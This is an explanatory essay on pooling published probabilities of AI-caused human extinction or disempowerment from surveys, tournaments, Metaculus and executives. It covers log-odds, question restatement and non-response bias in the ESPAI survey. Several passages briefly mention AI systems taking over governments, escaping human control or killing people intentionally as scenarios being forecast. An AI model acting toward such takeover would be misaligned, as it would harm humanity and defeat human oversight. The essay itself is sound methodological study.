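# Combining estimates of AI catastrophe risk from surveys, tournaments, markets and AI companies

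## Four kinds of source and why their numbers differ

Estimates of catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence, often called "p(doom)", are probabilities that AI will kill a large part of humanity or permanently end human control over the future. AI researchers, forecasters and company executives have published estimates that vary widely. In one group of forecasters, the median for human extinction caused by AI by 2100 was 0.38%. In a group of AI safety specialists, the median for a broader outcome was 25%. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists individuals' public estimates, which run from 10–20% for Geoffrey Hinton to 99.9% for Roman Yampolskiy, both computer scientists.

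No AI catastrophe has ever happened, so estimates of the risk can't be checked against past cases. Anyone who needs a single number, for a national risk register or to split a research budget, has to combine other people's judgments. Those judgments depend a good deal on the setting in which they were collected. The four main kinds of source are expert surveys, forecasting tournaments and panels, prediction markets and platforms, and public statements by AI companies or their staff.

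### The four venues

Expert survey organisers pick people for their knowledge of AI and ask them for a number. The best-known survey is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which the research group AI Impacts sends to researchers who have published in leading AI venues. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports that 2,778 researchers took part in October 2023, about 15% of those contacted. One question was about the chance of AI causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Disempowerment here means a permanent and severe loss of human control over the future, which need not involve mass death. AI Impacts paid people for taking part, and nobody scores the answers. Grace and colleagues note that their respondents are experts in AI research and might lack general forecasting skill.

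Forecasting tournaments reward accurate predictions. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. Some were experts on AI or on other threats such as nuclear war. Others were superforecasters, generalists with a record of high accuracy on short-range, mostly geopolitical questions. Participants wrote out their reasons, argued in teams and revised their numbers. Hadshar, in a write-up produced with the institute, defines the event they forecast as AI causing human extinction or reducing the global population below 5,000. Nobody can score a forecast about 2100 for many decades, so for the long-range questions the institute rewarded people for predicting what the other participants would answer.

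Since 2025, the same institute has run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a recurring survey of experts, superforecasters and the public. In May and June 2026, the institute asked respondents about an AI catastrophe, defined as an event caused by AI in which more than 10% of the people alive die within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the median expert gave two conditional forecasts, a 2% chance of a catastrophe by 2100 if AI progress up to 2030 is slow and a 10% chance if it is rapid.

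On a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, and the price works as a rough probability. Metaculus is an online forecasting platform where volunteers enter probabilities and earn points for accuracy instead of betting. Its closest match to the XPT event is a question the user lbiii posted in August 2024, *Before 2100, will AI cause the human population to fall below 5000*. The forecast was 2% in October 2025, with 76 forecasters. The question should resolve in July 2100, so forecasts can't be scored until then, and anyone who correctly forecasts extinction won't be alive to receive the points. An updated version of *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) gives another Metaculus forecast, for extinction or near-extinction by 2100 from any cause. That forecast was 5% in March 2026, with AI contributing about 3 percentage points.

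Executives and staff at AI companies give their numbers in interviews and other public appearances, where nobody fixes the question in advance. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has put the chance that "something goes really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization" at 10–25% (quoted in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, 2025). The remark is undated, and "catastrophically wrong" could mean extinction or something well short of it. Nobody will ever score his estimate for accuracy. Amodei also runs a company whose investors and regulators are part of his audience.

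### A working set of five estimates

Five published medians cover most of this spread, and they make a convenient set for trying out methods of combination.

| Who answered | When | Respondents | Event | Horizon | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XPT superforecasters | June–October 2022 | 88 | AI causes extinction or cuts the population below 5,000 | by 2100 | 0.38% |
| Metaculus users | October 2025 | 76 | AI cuts the population below 5,000 | before 2100 | 2% |
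| XPT AI experts | June–October 2022 | 29 | AI causes extinction or cuts the population below 5,000 | by 2100 | 3% |
| AI researchers (ESPAI) | October 2023 | 1,321 | AI causes extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment | none | 5% |
| AI safety leaders | February 2026 | 59 | extinction or permanent disempowerment, cause not specified | before 2100 | 25% |

The last row comes from a survey of people invited to a summit on existential risk, many of whom work full time on preventing the outcome the survey asked about. It counts as an expert survey, but its population is very different from ESPAI's. The organisers asked about human extinction or disempowerment before 2100 without naming AI as the cause, so respondents could have included nuclear war or an engineered pandemic. Most of the 25% probably does concern AI, given who was surveyed, but the figure is an upper limit on the group's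 median for AI alone.

The table has no row for company statements. Amodei's range is the obvious candidate, but it has no defined event or date, so it can't be listed alongside the other estimates.

### Odds, log-odds and two kinds of average

Percentages are a poor scale for comparing small risks. The difference between 0.38% and 3% looks trivial beside the difference between 3% and 25%, although each is roughly an eightfold increase. Odds and log-odds deal with this. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't:

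odds = p / (1 − p)

The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. For the ESPAI median of 5%, the odds are 0.05 / 0.95 = 0.0526, or 1 to 19, and the logarithm of 0.0526 is −2.94. To get back from a log-odds value x to a probability, the formula is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

and with x = −2.94 it returns 5%. An even chance has log-odds of 0, and anything less likely than that has a negative value.

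On this log-odds scale, the values in the working set are −5.57, −3.89, −3.48, −2.94 and −1.10. The gap between the XPT superforecasters and the XPT experts is 2.09 units, about the same as the 2.38 units between those experts and the safety leaders. Adding a constant to the log-odds multiplies the odds by a constant. If some feature of a question doubled everybody's odds, it would add 0.69 (the logarithm of 2) to every answer, which would move 0.38% to 0.76% and 25% to 40%. The scale is therefore useful for describing biases, which plausibly multiply small and large odds by the same factor.

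All five figures in the table are medians, the middle answer when the answers are put in order. The mean is the sum of the answers divided by their number, and on this subject it can be very different from the median. Suppose five people answer 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 5% and 90%. The median is 1% and the mean is 19.3%, almost all of it due to one person. Real data can show a similar gap. In January 2025, when Metaculus' *Before 2100, will AI cause the human population to fall below 5000* had 44 forecasters, the median was 1.0% and the mean was 19.1%. For the ESPAI question, which had a median of 5%, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean of 16.2%. A writer can therefore make the risk look more or less frightening by choosing which average to quote, and still cite the survey correctly. Either average is legitimate, but comparing one group's mean with another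 group's median is close to worthless.

### What goes into a reported figure

It helps to write down what might separate the number a venue publishes from what its people actually think. In log-odds:

reported figure = considered belief + effect of who answered + effect of how they were asked + effect of incentives + noise

The considered belief is what the whole group would report if every member answered a clear question after careful thought and had no reason to distort the answer. For ESPAI, the group is all the researchers on the mailing list, but for Metaculus it is harder to define because anyone can join. The next three terms together make up venue bias, the systematic shift a venue introduces into its numbers. Noise covers individual quirks, such as a misread question or a number picked because it is round.

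A larger sample reduces noise but not bias. In a small group the noise can be large. Grace and colleagues give the 95% confidence interval around the XPT experts' 3% as 0.49% to 10%, and individual answers vary far more than that. In *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, an analysis of the XPT data, the annual AI extinction risk at the 95th percentile of answers is about 489,000 times the risk at the 5th percentile, even after excluding people who answered exactly zero. The ESPAI median is much less noisy because the survey had 1,321 respondents. But if the researchers who ignored the invitation hold different views from those who answered it, a sample ten times the size would have the same bias.

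A public event on AI risk at Harvard University shows how far the bias terms can move a number. The organisers asked the audience a question adapted from ESPAI, with almost the same wording. Before the event began, the median answer was in the 40–60% band, compared with 5% among the AI researchers. That is a shift of about 2.9 in log-odds, larger than the gap between the XPT experts and the safety leaders. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* names self-selection as a likely reason. It also lists other differences between the two surveys: a parenthesis added to the question, answer bands instead of free numbers, and more than two years of AI progress. Because who was asked, how and when all changed at once, nobody can now separate their effects. To isolate one term, an organiser has to vary it alone, ideally by randomly assigning people to different versions of a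 question.

Incentives are the hardest of the bias terms to measure. An executive may gain from sounding responsible, or from making the product sound powerful enough to be dangerous, and it is not obvious whether the net effect raises or lowers their estimate. A tournament participant who is rewarded for predicting other people's answers has some reason to shift their own answer toward what they expect others to say. Whether this happened in the XPT, and by how much, is an open question.

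### Misreported belief and mistaken belief

All of this concerns the gap between a group's published figure and its considered belief. A second gap lies between that belief and the world:

considered belief = best-supported estimate + mistake

"Best-supported estimate" here means the probability that an ideally careful forecaster would reach from the evidence available at the time, since the catastrophe will either happen or not and there is no frequency to observe. A group can report exactly what it believes and still be far from this estimate.

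The two gaps call for different evidence. Researchers can look for misreporting now by testing several wordings, comparing people who answered a survey with people who didn't, or asking people privately about views they have already stated publicly. They can therefore often correct for it, at least roughly. The natural test for mistakes about the world is the outcome, but *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) describes the subject as one "with slow accuracy feedback and elusive proxies for long-run outcomes".

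The two XPT rows show why the distinction matters. Superforecasters and AI experts answered the same question in the same months under the same rules, so wording and incentives should have affected both groups in about the same way. Their odds still differed by a factor of eight. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that four months of discussion, with incentives for participants to share their best arguments, did not materially move either group. Part of the gap may reflect which experts agreed to take part. The rest looks like real disagreement, in which case at least one group is mistaken, and adjusting for wording can't show which. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the two groups about equally accurate overall on the 38 shorter-range questions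 that had resolved by mid-2025, so those results have not settled the disagreement.

Disagreement between groups can reveal some mistakes, but it can't reveal a shared bias, where every group errs in the same direction. If everyone's considered belief is too low by one unit of log-odds because everyone underrates the same danger, the five figures will be exactly as far apart as they are now. A shared bias could just as well make every venue's figure too high.

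### Why the average of the table means little

The simple average of the five figures is 7.1%, but it has several flaws.

An average of these estimates combines answers to different questions. The XPT superforecasters gave 2.13% for an AI catastrophe and 0.38% for AI extinction, both by 2100, so the choice of event alone can change a group's number more than fivefold. The ESPAI figure has no end date, and the safety leaders' figure doesn't specify a cause. The answers also come from different years. XPT forecasters stopped updating on 31 October 2022, before the launch of ChatGPT, while the safety leaders answered in 2026. LEAP's experts thought an AI catastrophe was five times as likely with rapid progress as with slow progress, so people who have seen more than three additional years of AI development may well give a different number for that reason alone.

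The average also weights the sources in a way nobody chose. The 59 safety leaders contribute 5 of its 7.1 percentage points, and without them it falls to 2.6%. The XPT counts twice because its organisers published two groups' estimates separately, while AI companies have no weight at all.

Anyone combining these figures therefore has to start by restating them as answers to one question, with the same event, cause and date. They then need to examine how each venue's respondents, wording and rewards affect its numbers, and correct for those effects where the evidence allows. There is little point in choosing a pooling rule, the formula that turns several probabilities into one, before doing this. They also need to estimate the remaining venue bias and the overlap between groups, because the same person can answer a survey, enter a tournament and post on Metaculus. None of these steps removes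 bias that all the sources share, which limits the decisions that the final number can support.

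## Restating the estimates as answers to one question

Combining estimates starts with choosing a target question. For the working set, human extinction caused by AI by 2100 is the easiest target, because the XPT superforecasters, the XPT experts and the Metaculus users have already answered it. The AI researchers and the safety leaders answered broader questions. An estimate can differ from the target in its event, its horizon (the date by which the event has to happen), its condition (what the forecasters had to assume) or its cause (which routes to disaster count as AI's doing). Data exist on how much some of these differences change the estimate, but for others only the direction is known and the size is a guess.

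### Event

Events called catastrophes differ enormously in size. The 10% threshold for an AI catastrophe means over 800 million deaths today. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) uses a far lower threshold. It reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and then revise. Over three rounds in late 2025, 272 experts judged 24 kinds of AI risk, each rating only the ones they knew about. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm. The top level began at 1 million deaths, $100 billion in losses or a comparable harm, such as the collapse of democracy worldwide. The panel's mean probability of reaching that level by September 2030, assuming current practices continue, was above 10% for 18 of the 24 risks.

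The XPT superforecasters gave a 0.01% probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030, and the AI experts gave 0.35%. These figures don't contradict the Delphi results, because the Delphi study counts much smaller harms. For example, it would count a cyberattack that cost $100 billion and killed nobody, which would fall far short of an AI catastrophe. The Delphi panel gave no probability for deaths on the scale of a catastrophe, so its answers can't be converted into estimates of catastrophe risk.

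Adding up the 18 figures doesn't work either, because the categories overlap. For example, an AI that helps someone make a bioweapon belongs under both weapons and dangerous capabilities. Saeri and colleagues also didn't ask for the chance of at least one catastrophe. If the 18 risks were independent and each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%, but if all 18 described the same disaster, it would still be 10%.

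Lowering the threshold for harm can even reverse which group gives the higher estimate. In the XPT, superforecasters' estimates of extinction risk were far below the experts'. In 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked LEAP's respondents how likely an AI-driven event was to kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median superforecaster said 70% and the median expert 62%.

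Converting between events works best when the same people have answered both questions, as they did in the XPT. The superforecasters' forecast for extinction by 2100 was 18% of their forecast for catastrophe (0.38% / 2.13%). Hadshar gives the AI experts' median for catastrophe as 12%, so their extinction forecast was 25% of their catastrophe forecast (3% / 12%). Multiplying a similar group's catastrophe forecast for 2100 by about 0.2 would give a fair first guess at its extinction forecast.

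The ratio of extinction risk to catastrophe risk varies widely by date and group. For 2050, the same superforecasters' ratio was 4% and the experts' was 22%. Hadshar lists two older Metaculus forecasts, 3.99% for an AI catastrophe by 2100 and 1.9% for AI extinction, which give a ratio of 48%. If we divide Metaculus' current 2% extinction figure by that ratio, we get a catastrophe figure of about 4%. If we use the XPT superforecasters' ratio for 2100 instead, we get about 11%.

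People disagree about the ratio, so anyone who uses another group's ratio also adopts that group's opinion about it. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports forecasts made in 2023 by 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics. The median worried participant gave a 32% chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. The same group's median for an existential catastrophe (extinction or a collapse lasting a million years) was 20%. The sceptics' medians were 1% and 0.12%. So the worried group thought that a disaster on that scale would probably become an existential catastrophe, while the sceptics thought it probably wouldn't, perhaps because people in remote places are hard to kill.

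Disempowerment is even harder to adjust for, because the ESPAI and safety-leader questions combine it with extinction and the XPT questions leave it out. Measuring the ratio between the two risks would require asking one group about each outcome separately, which none of the organisers did. Comparing answers from different groups wouldn't isolate that ratio, because the groups also differ in who answered, when they answered and how they were rewarded.

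If everyone in a group answers consistently, the group's median for extinction alone can't be higher than its median for "extinction or disempowerment", because extinction is one way for that to come true. No such limit applies between disempowerment and AI catastrophe, because either could happen without the other. An AI catastrophe could kill a fifth of humanity and leave the survivors in charge, and AI systems could take over governments and economies without killing many people.

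People may also disagree about what counts as disempowerment. In Rosenberg and colleagues' project, the worried group's median date for AI displacing humans as "the primary force that determines what happens in the future" was 2045, yet the group put the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at only 20%. Some participants didn't think displacement was necessarily bad. A survey respondent who agreed with them might not count displacement when estimating the probability of "severe disempowerment", while another might.

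### Horizon

The simplest way to move an estimate from one date to another is to assume a constant hazard, meaning that the event is equally likely in every year as long as it hasn't happened yet. If its probability over the next t years is p, its probability over the next T years is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^(T / t)

Here 1 − p is the chance of getting through t years without the event, and the exponent T / t is the number of t-year periods in T years.

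The XPT participants gave forecasts for both 2050 and 2100, so their answers can test the formula. They finished in October 2022, about 28 years before the end of 2050 and 78 years before the end of 2100, so the exponent is 78 / 28, or 2.79. The AI experts gave 1.1% for extinction by 2050. The formula converts this to 1 − 0.989^2.79, or 3.0%, by 2100, and the experts' actual answer was 3%.

| Group and event | Stated for 2050 | Constant hazard gives for 2100 | Stated for 2100 |
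|---|---|---|---|
| XPT AI experts, extinction | 1.1% | 3.0% | 3% |
| XPT AI experts, catastrophe | 5% | 13.3% | 12% |
| XPT superforecasters, catastrophe | 0.73% | 2.0% | 2.13% |
| XPT superforecasters, extinction | 0.03% | 0.08% | 0.38% |

The formula works well for three of the forecasts but fails badly for the superforecasters' forecast of extinction. Their figure for 2100 is more than four times what a constant hazard would give, so they seem to have expected the danger to grow after 2050. Perhaps they thought AI could kill a great many people by mid-century but not everyone until much later.

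The formula fails in all four cases when it starts from 2030. The experts gave 0.02% for extinction by 2030, which a constant hazard would turn into 0.07% by 2050, about a sixteenth of their actual answer. For LEAP's more recent forecasts, the formula's result is too high. With rapid progress, the experts' 5% for an AI catastrophe by 2050 would become 14% by 2100, but they said 10%. A constant hazard is good enough for moving a long-range estimate by a decade or two, but not for extending a five-year forecast across the century, which is another reason not to extrapolate from the Delphi study.

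An undated question gives no value for t in the formula, so the correction has to come from asking the question with and without a date. Grace and colleagues gave 655 other respondents the ESPAI question with "within the next 100 years" added. The median was 5% for both versions, and the mean was 14.4% with the date and 16.2% without it, so the missing date seems to matter little for AI researchers.

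Removing the end date would matter a great deal for some other groups. Rosenberg and colleagues also asked about a broader set of bad outcomes, including very low human well-being. For the period before 2100, the worried group gave 35% and the sceptics 7.6%. Over the next thousand years, the two groups nearly agreed, at 40% and 30%. The sceptics' figure is about four times as high over the longer period, while the worried group's barely changes.

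Some questions set a deadline relative to an event instead of a calendar date. In *Five years after AGI, will humans be extinct?*, a Metaculus question by will_aldred (2024), 142 forecasters put the chance at 2%. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do any job a person can. Multiplying the 2% by the chance that AGI arrives by 2095 gives a minimum estimate for extinction by 2100, because humans could also die out before AGI or more than five years after it. If AGI has a 90% chance of arriving by 2095, that minimum is 1.8%.

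### Condition

To turn LEAP's conditional forecasts for 2100 (2% with slow AI progress, 10% with rapid) into an overall probability, someone has to give each scenario a weight. The law of total probability then combines the forecasts:

P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe | slow) × P(slow) + P(catastrophe | rapid) × P(rapid)

The vertical bar means "given". Someone who puts 25% on rapid progress and 75% on slow progress gets 0.02 × 0.75 + 0.10 × 0.25 = 4%. Someone who puts 75% on rapid progress gets 8%. Two people who accept both of LEAP's conditional forecasts can therefore differ by a factor of two only because they disagree about the pace of AI progress.

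LEAP doesn't provide the weight. The 23% for rapid progress in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* is the average expert's guess at the share of panellists who will choose that scenario in 2030, not a probability.

The calculation also leaves out the middle scenario between slow and rapid progress. Suppose someone gives 25% to slow progress, 50% to the middle scenario and 25% to rapid progress, and the risk in the middle scenario is between 2% and 10%. The total risk is then between 4% and 8%, so the missing forecast matters as much as the change of weights did.

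The law holds for each person's probabilities but not for a group's medians. Suppose three people give 1%, 2% and 9% for slow progress and, in the same order, 30%, 5% and 10% for rapid progress. The medians are 2% and 10%, the same as LEAP's. With equal weights on the two scenarios, combining the medians gives 6%. Combining each person's answers gives 15.5%, 3.5% and 9.5%, with a median of 9.5%. Real respondents also disagree about the weights, and people who expect rapid progress may well be the ones who find it most dangerous. An organiser with the individual answers should combine each person's answers first, then take the median. Anyone who has only the published medians should treat 4% and 8% as approximate.

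Even an estimate with no stated condition depends on what the forecasters expected to happen. After the XPT, its organisers asked some of the participants to assume that AGI would arrive by 2070. Hadshar reports that 78 superforecasters, whose median for AI extinction by 2100 had been 0.225%, then gave 1% for extinction by the same date. The AI experts who answered went from 2% to 6%. Part of the rise may come from the wording, since the follow-up question covered extinction from any cause. Still, the superforecasters' low unconditional figure seems to rest partly on their doubts in 2022 that AGI would arrive by 2070. For someone nearly certain that it will, the 1% is a better guide to the risk the superforecasters saw in such a world.

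Organisers sometimes write a condition into the question, and people who quote the result can easily leave it out. The Delphi figures above all assume business as usual. When Saeri and colleagues told the same experts to assume "pragmatic mitigations", the highest of the 24 figures, for dangerous AI capabilities, fell from 21.5% to about 12%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that the organisers of the Harvard event added the word "unimpeded" to the ESPAI question. Answers to that version estimate the risk if nobody impedes AI, so an overall figure would also need the chance that somebody does and the risk that would remain if they did.

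### Cause

Which disasters count as "caused by AI" depends on the question. A terrorist group might misuse AI to design a pathogen, two nuclear powers might go to war because an automated warning system gave a false alarm, or people might lose control of AI systems that pursue goals of their own.

The main ESPAI question was about "future AI advances" causing extinction or disempowerment, which covers all of these routes. Grace and colleagues gave another group of 661 respondents a version about "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". This version excludes misuse by people who stay in full control of their AI, and a war in which AI did exactly what its operators wanted. Because it covers fewer routes, its probability should be the same or lower, but the median was 10%, twice that of the broader question. The difference between the two medians can't be used to correct for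 cause, since it has the wrong sign.

Rosenberg and colleagues counted a catastrophe as caused by AI if more than 80% of a panel of researchers believes it wouldn't have happened without AI developments after 2022. This test is clear but very broad, since it covers misuse and any war that AI set off. For LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute describes a catastrophe "directly caused by AI", which might exclude a war in which AI only gave bad advice to a general. LEAP's respondents disagreed about what would qualify, and some argued that AI is becoming so entangled with every other danger that a catastrophe without it is hard to imagine.

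The definition matters more for some groups than for others. Rosenberg and colleagues asked separately about three ways in which AI could cause extinction by 2100. The worried group's medians were 0.5% for misuse by humans, 12% for AI killing everyone intentionally and 3% for AI doing so unintentionally. The sceptics' medians were 0.03%, 0.02% and 0.01%. Adding medians is only approximate, but misuse makes up about 3% of the worried group's total and half of the sceptics', so excluding it would make the two groups look further apart in relative terms.

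If a question names no cause, its estimate has to be multiplied by the share of the risk that respondents attribute to AI. The Forecasting Research Institute calculated this share for LEAP by dividing each person's AI figure by the same person's figure for all causes and then taking the median. The median expert attributed 67% of the risk of a global catastrophe by 2100 to AI if progress is rapid, and roughly 30% if it is slow. These shares can't simply be applied to the safety leaders, who would probably attribute more of the risk to AI than LEAP's experts do.

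### When to convert an estimate and when to leave it out

A workable rule is to convert an estimate when the same group, or a very similar one, has answered both versions of the question. If one correction has to be guessed, the estimate becomes a range. The estimate is left out if two or more corrections have to be guessed, because the errors multiply, or if nobody can say what event or date the speaker had in mind. Dario Amodei's 10–25% is left out for the last reason.

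| Estimate | Mismatch with AI extinction by 2100 | Treatment | Restated figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| XPT superforecasters, 0.38% | none | keep | 0.38% |
| Metaculus users, 2% | none | keep | 2% |
| XPT AI experts, 3% | none | keep | 3% |
| AI researchers (ESPAI), 5% | event includes disempowerment; no end date | give a range | 0.4–5% |
| AI safety leaders, 25% | event includes disempowerment; no cause named | leave out | at most 25% |

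The ESPAI range takes two steps, which are adjusting the end date to 2100 and estimating what share of the risk is extinction. The version of the question with a 100-year limit, which also had a median of 5%, runs to 2123. Assuming a constant hazard lowers that to 3.9% by 2100, an adjustment small enough to be fairly safe. The extinction share is a guess. If it is only a tenth, the figure drops to 0.4%. If all the risk is extinction and falls before 2100, the figure stays at 5%. No data support the choice of a tenth, and someone who thinks AI systems in control would have little reason to kill everyone could defend a lower figure.

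Restating the safety leaders' 25% would require guessing both the share that is extinction and the share due to AI. With a tenth for extinction and LEAP's lower share of 30% for AI, the 25% would shrink to 0.75%. The possible range is therefore 0.75% to 25%, which is too wide to be very informative.

However, leaving out the safety leaders, who are the most worried group in the set, lowers any average for a reason unrelated to whether they are right. The fair approach is to publish two pooled figures, one calculated without them and one with their 25% as an upper limit.

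A different target would change which estimates need correcting. If the question were extinction or disempowerment before 2100 from any cause, the safety leaders' 25% would need no correction, while the XPT and Metaculus figures would become lower limits. Analysts should choose the target before seeing the numbers, because someone who chose it afterwards could pick one that gives the high or low result they want. The five original figures are still useful for comparing how pooling rules combine estimates that range from 0.38% to 25%.

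## Expert surveys and who answers them

Adjusting the ESPAI estimate for a different event or date doesn't correct for who answered the survey. Most of the researchers AI Impacts contacted in 2023 didn't take part. If worried researchers were more likely to reply than unworried ones, the median of 5% is too high for the field as a whole.

### How ESPAI recruits its respondents

Grace and colleagues listed about 21,800 people who had published in 2022 at one of five large AI conferences or in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*, and found email addresses for 20,066 of them. About 1,600 addresses failed. Of the remaining 18,459 people, 2,778 answered at least one question, a response rate of 15%.

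The organisers tried to attract people with no special interest in AI risk. Their invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress". They offered $50 to a random 5% of the list and nothing to another 5%, found that the group offered money replied at a substantially higher rate, and then extended the offer to everyone. The survey took about 16 minutes. The organisers sent at least four reminders.

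Each respondent got one of three versions of the extinction question, chosen at random. The 5% in the working set comes from 1,321 answers, about half the sample, because the other respondents were given a different version. Nearly all respondents also answered a second question, in which they had to suppose that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than people, and divide 100 percentage points among five long-run outcomes. The median for "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" was 5%, and 57.8% of respondents gave it at least 5%. This question got 2,704 answers, which makes it more useful for studying who replied.

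AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024 but hadn't published the results by March 2026, so the 2023 figures are the ones to use.

### Do worried researchers reply more often?

Soon after the 2023 results came out, Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* suggested that the survey might be "biased toward an alarmist perspective". This could happen if researchers who worry about where AI is heading are more willing to spend 15 minutes on a survey about it than those who find the subject silly.

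The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a well-known critic of AI, refused to answer the survey that Müller and Bostrom (2016) ran in 2012 and 2013 and report in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*. He told them that talk of imminent superintelligence was "misguided" and their questionnaire "a waste of time". They then pressed 28 people who hadn't replied and got three answers, too few to show whether Dreyfus was typical of people who didn't answer.

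Katja Grace, who leads ESPAI, responds to the charge in AI Impacts' *FAQ* of October 2025. Of the people who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end, so hardly anyone left after seeing the questions about extinction. Even if all the missing answers would have come from the least worried people, the true median would be the current 45th percentile, which is 5%, the same as the reported median. About 15% of those who opened the survey left without answering anything. They could have seen at most three pages, and only the third mentioned extinction.

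Her best evidence is that respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median probability of 5% for extinction or disempowerment. For these respondents, the subject had come up in conversation a few times at most. Only 10.3% of respondents had given it "a great deal" of thought.

The median is still 5% without the AI safety campaigners, so they did not produce that figure by flooding the survey. There could still be a subtler bias. More than 15,000 of the people AI Impacts contacted never opened the survey, and the low drop-out rate provides no information about them. People who have barely thought about superintelligence may still find the future of AI alarming, or may think the whole topic is hype, and either attitude could affect both whether they reply and what they answer.

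In 2024 AI Impacts invited people who didn't want to take part in its survey to say why. Out of tens of thousands of people, twelve did. Two of them said they feared that such research could lead to campaigns to slow AI down, or draw attention from present risks to long-term ones. Those two would probably have given low probabilities, but we can't base an estimate on twelve volunteers.

### Reweighting by known traits

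The usual correction for non-response is to give more weight to groups that replied less often:

corrected share = sum over groups of (group's share of the population × share of its respondents who said 5% or more)

Grace and colleagues looked up public information on 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. The share of women among respondents was 66% of the share among non-respondents. If women made up 10% of everyone on the list, they made up about 7% of respondents. Suppose 50% of the men and 40% of the women who replied put the risk at 5% or more. The uncorrected share giving that answer is 0.93 × 50% + 0.07 × 40% = 49.3%. Weighting women up to 10% gives a corrected share of 0.90 × 50% + 0.10 × 40% = 49.0%. Even if no woman had given that answer, the correction would only lower the share from 46.5% to 45%.

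The other known traits make about as little difference. People who worked in industry were 61% as common among respondents, but the median estimate for extinction was 5% in both industry and academia. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to reply as the average person on the list. Of those who did, 59.0% gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, close to the 57.8% for the whole sample. People in Asia were 84% as likely to reply. Respondents who had studied there as undergraduates gave a median of 10%, so correcting for region would, if anything, raise the estimate.

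Reweighting only works if, within each group, the people who replied have similar views to those who didn't. If worried experts were twice as likely to reply as unworried ones, among both women and men, giving women more weight would not correct the bias. To correct it, an analyst would have to weight by worry, which requires knowing how worried the non-respondents are.

### Worst-case bounds

It is possible to assume nothing whatever about the non-respondents. Let r be the response rate and s the share of respondents who said 5% or more. The lowest possible share in the population is the one in which no non-respondent would have said so, and the highest is the one in which all of them would have:

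lowest = r × s

highest = r × s + (1 − r)

If 15% of the people surveyed reply, and half of them put the risk at 5% or more, the true share who hold that view is between 7.5% (if no non-respondents share it) and 92.5% (if all of them do). However large the sample, the gap between these bounds equals the share who didn't reply, here 85 percentage points. The population median has no useful bounds, because non-respondents are a majority and their answers could put it anywhere.

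Whatever other researchers believe, about 1,560 (57.8% of the 2,704 who answered) gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. This lower bound is enough to refute the claim that nobody who works in AI is worried. AI Impacts gives refuting that claim as one reason for running the survey.

The bounds are much tighter when fewer answers are missing. Of the 3,270 people who opened the survey, 566 did not answer the question about long-run outcomes. If all 566 would have said less than 5%, the share at or above 5% would fall from 57.8% of those who answered to 48% of everyone who opened the survey. That change is moderate, so nearly all the uncertainty comes from people who never opened the survey.

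The same arithmetic can be used to check headlines. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers who responded favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. If the response rate was similar to ESPAI's, this result would guarantee only that at least 7.5% of the people contacted held that view.

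### A selection model

A selection model is a compromise between assuming that non-respondents think like respondents and assuming nothing about them. The analyst picks a value for R, the number of times more likely worried people were to reply, and works out what the population would then look like. Taking "worried" to mean an answer of 5% or more:

population odds = sample odds / R

These are the odds that a randomly chosen researcher is worried, not the odds of a catastrophe. If half the sample is worried, the sample odds are 1. If worried researchers were twice as likely to reply as the others (R = 2), the population odds are 1/2, so a third of the population is worried. With an overall response rate of 15%, this would mean that 22.5% of worried researchers and 11.25% of the others replied.

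The model also gives the population median's position in the sample. In this example the unworried are two thirds of the population, so the median person is one of them, three quarters of the way up that group (0.5 / 0.667 = 0.75). The unworried fill the bottom half of the sample, so the population median falls at the sample's 37.5th percentile (0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375).

In ESPAI's data, the worried share on the question about extremely bad outcomes was 57.8% rather than half. With that share, different values of R give the following results.

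| R | Share of all researchers at or above 5% | Position of the population median in the sample |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 73% | 61st percentile |
| 1 | 58% | 50th percentile |
| 1.37 | 50% | 42nd percentile |
| 2 | 41% | 36th percentile |
| 3 | 31% | 31st percentile |

About 42% of respondents gave an answer under 5%. If researchers who put the risk at 5% or higher were only 37% more likely to reply than the others, the true median would be right around 5%, and any stronger selection would push it lower. Working in industry seems to have affected researchers' chance of replying by more than that.

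On the other hand, the invitation was a vague email about "AI progress", so views on extinction are unlikely to have had a huge effect on who replied. Values of R between 1 and 2 look plausible, which would make the true median 5% or somewhat less. Grace and colleagues have published the anonymised answers, so anyone can choose a value of R and look up the matching percentile.

The model makes the crude assumption that someone who puts the risk at 5% is as likely to reply as someone who puts it at 90%. If people are steadily more likely to reply the more worried they are, the highest answers are the most overrepresented, and the sample's mean is further off than its median.

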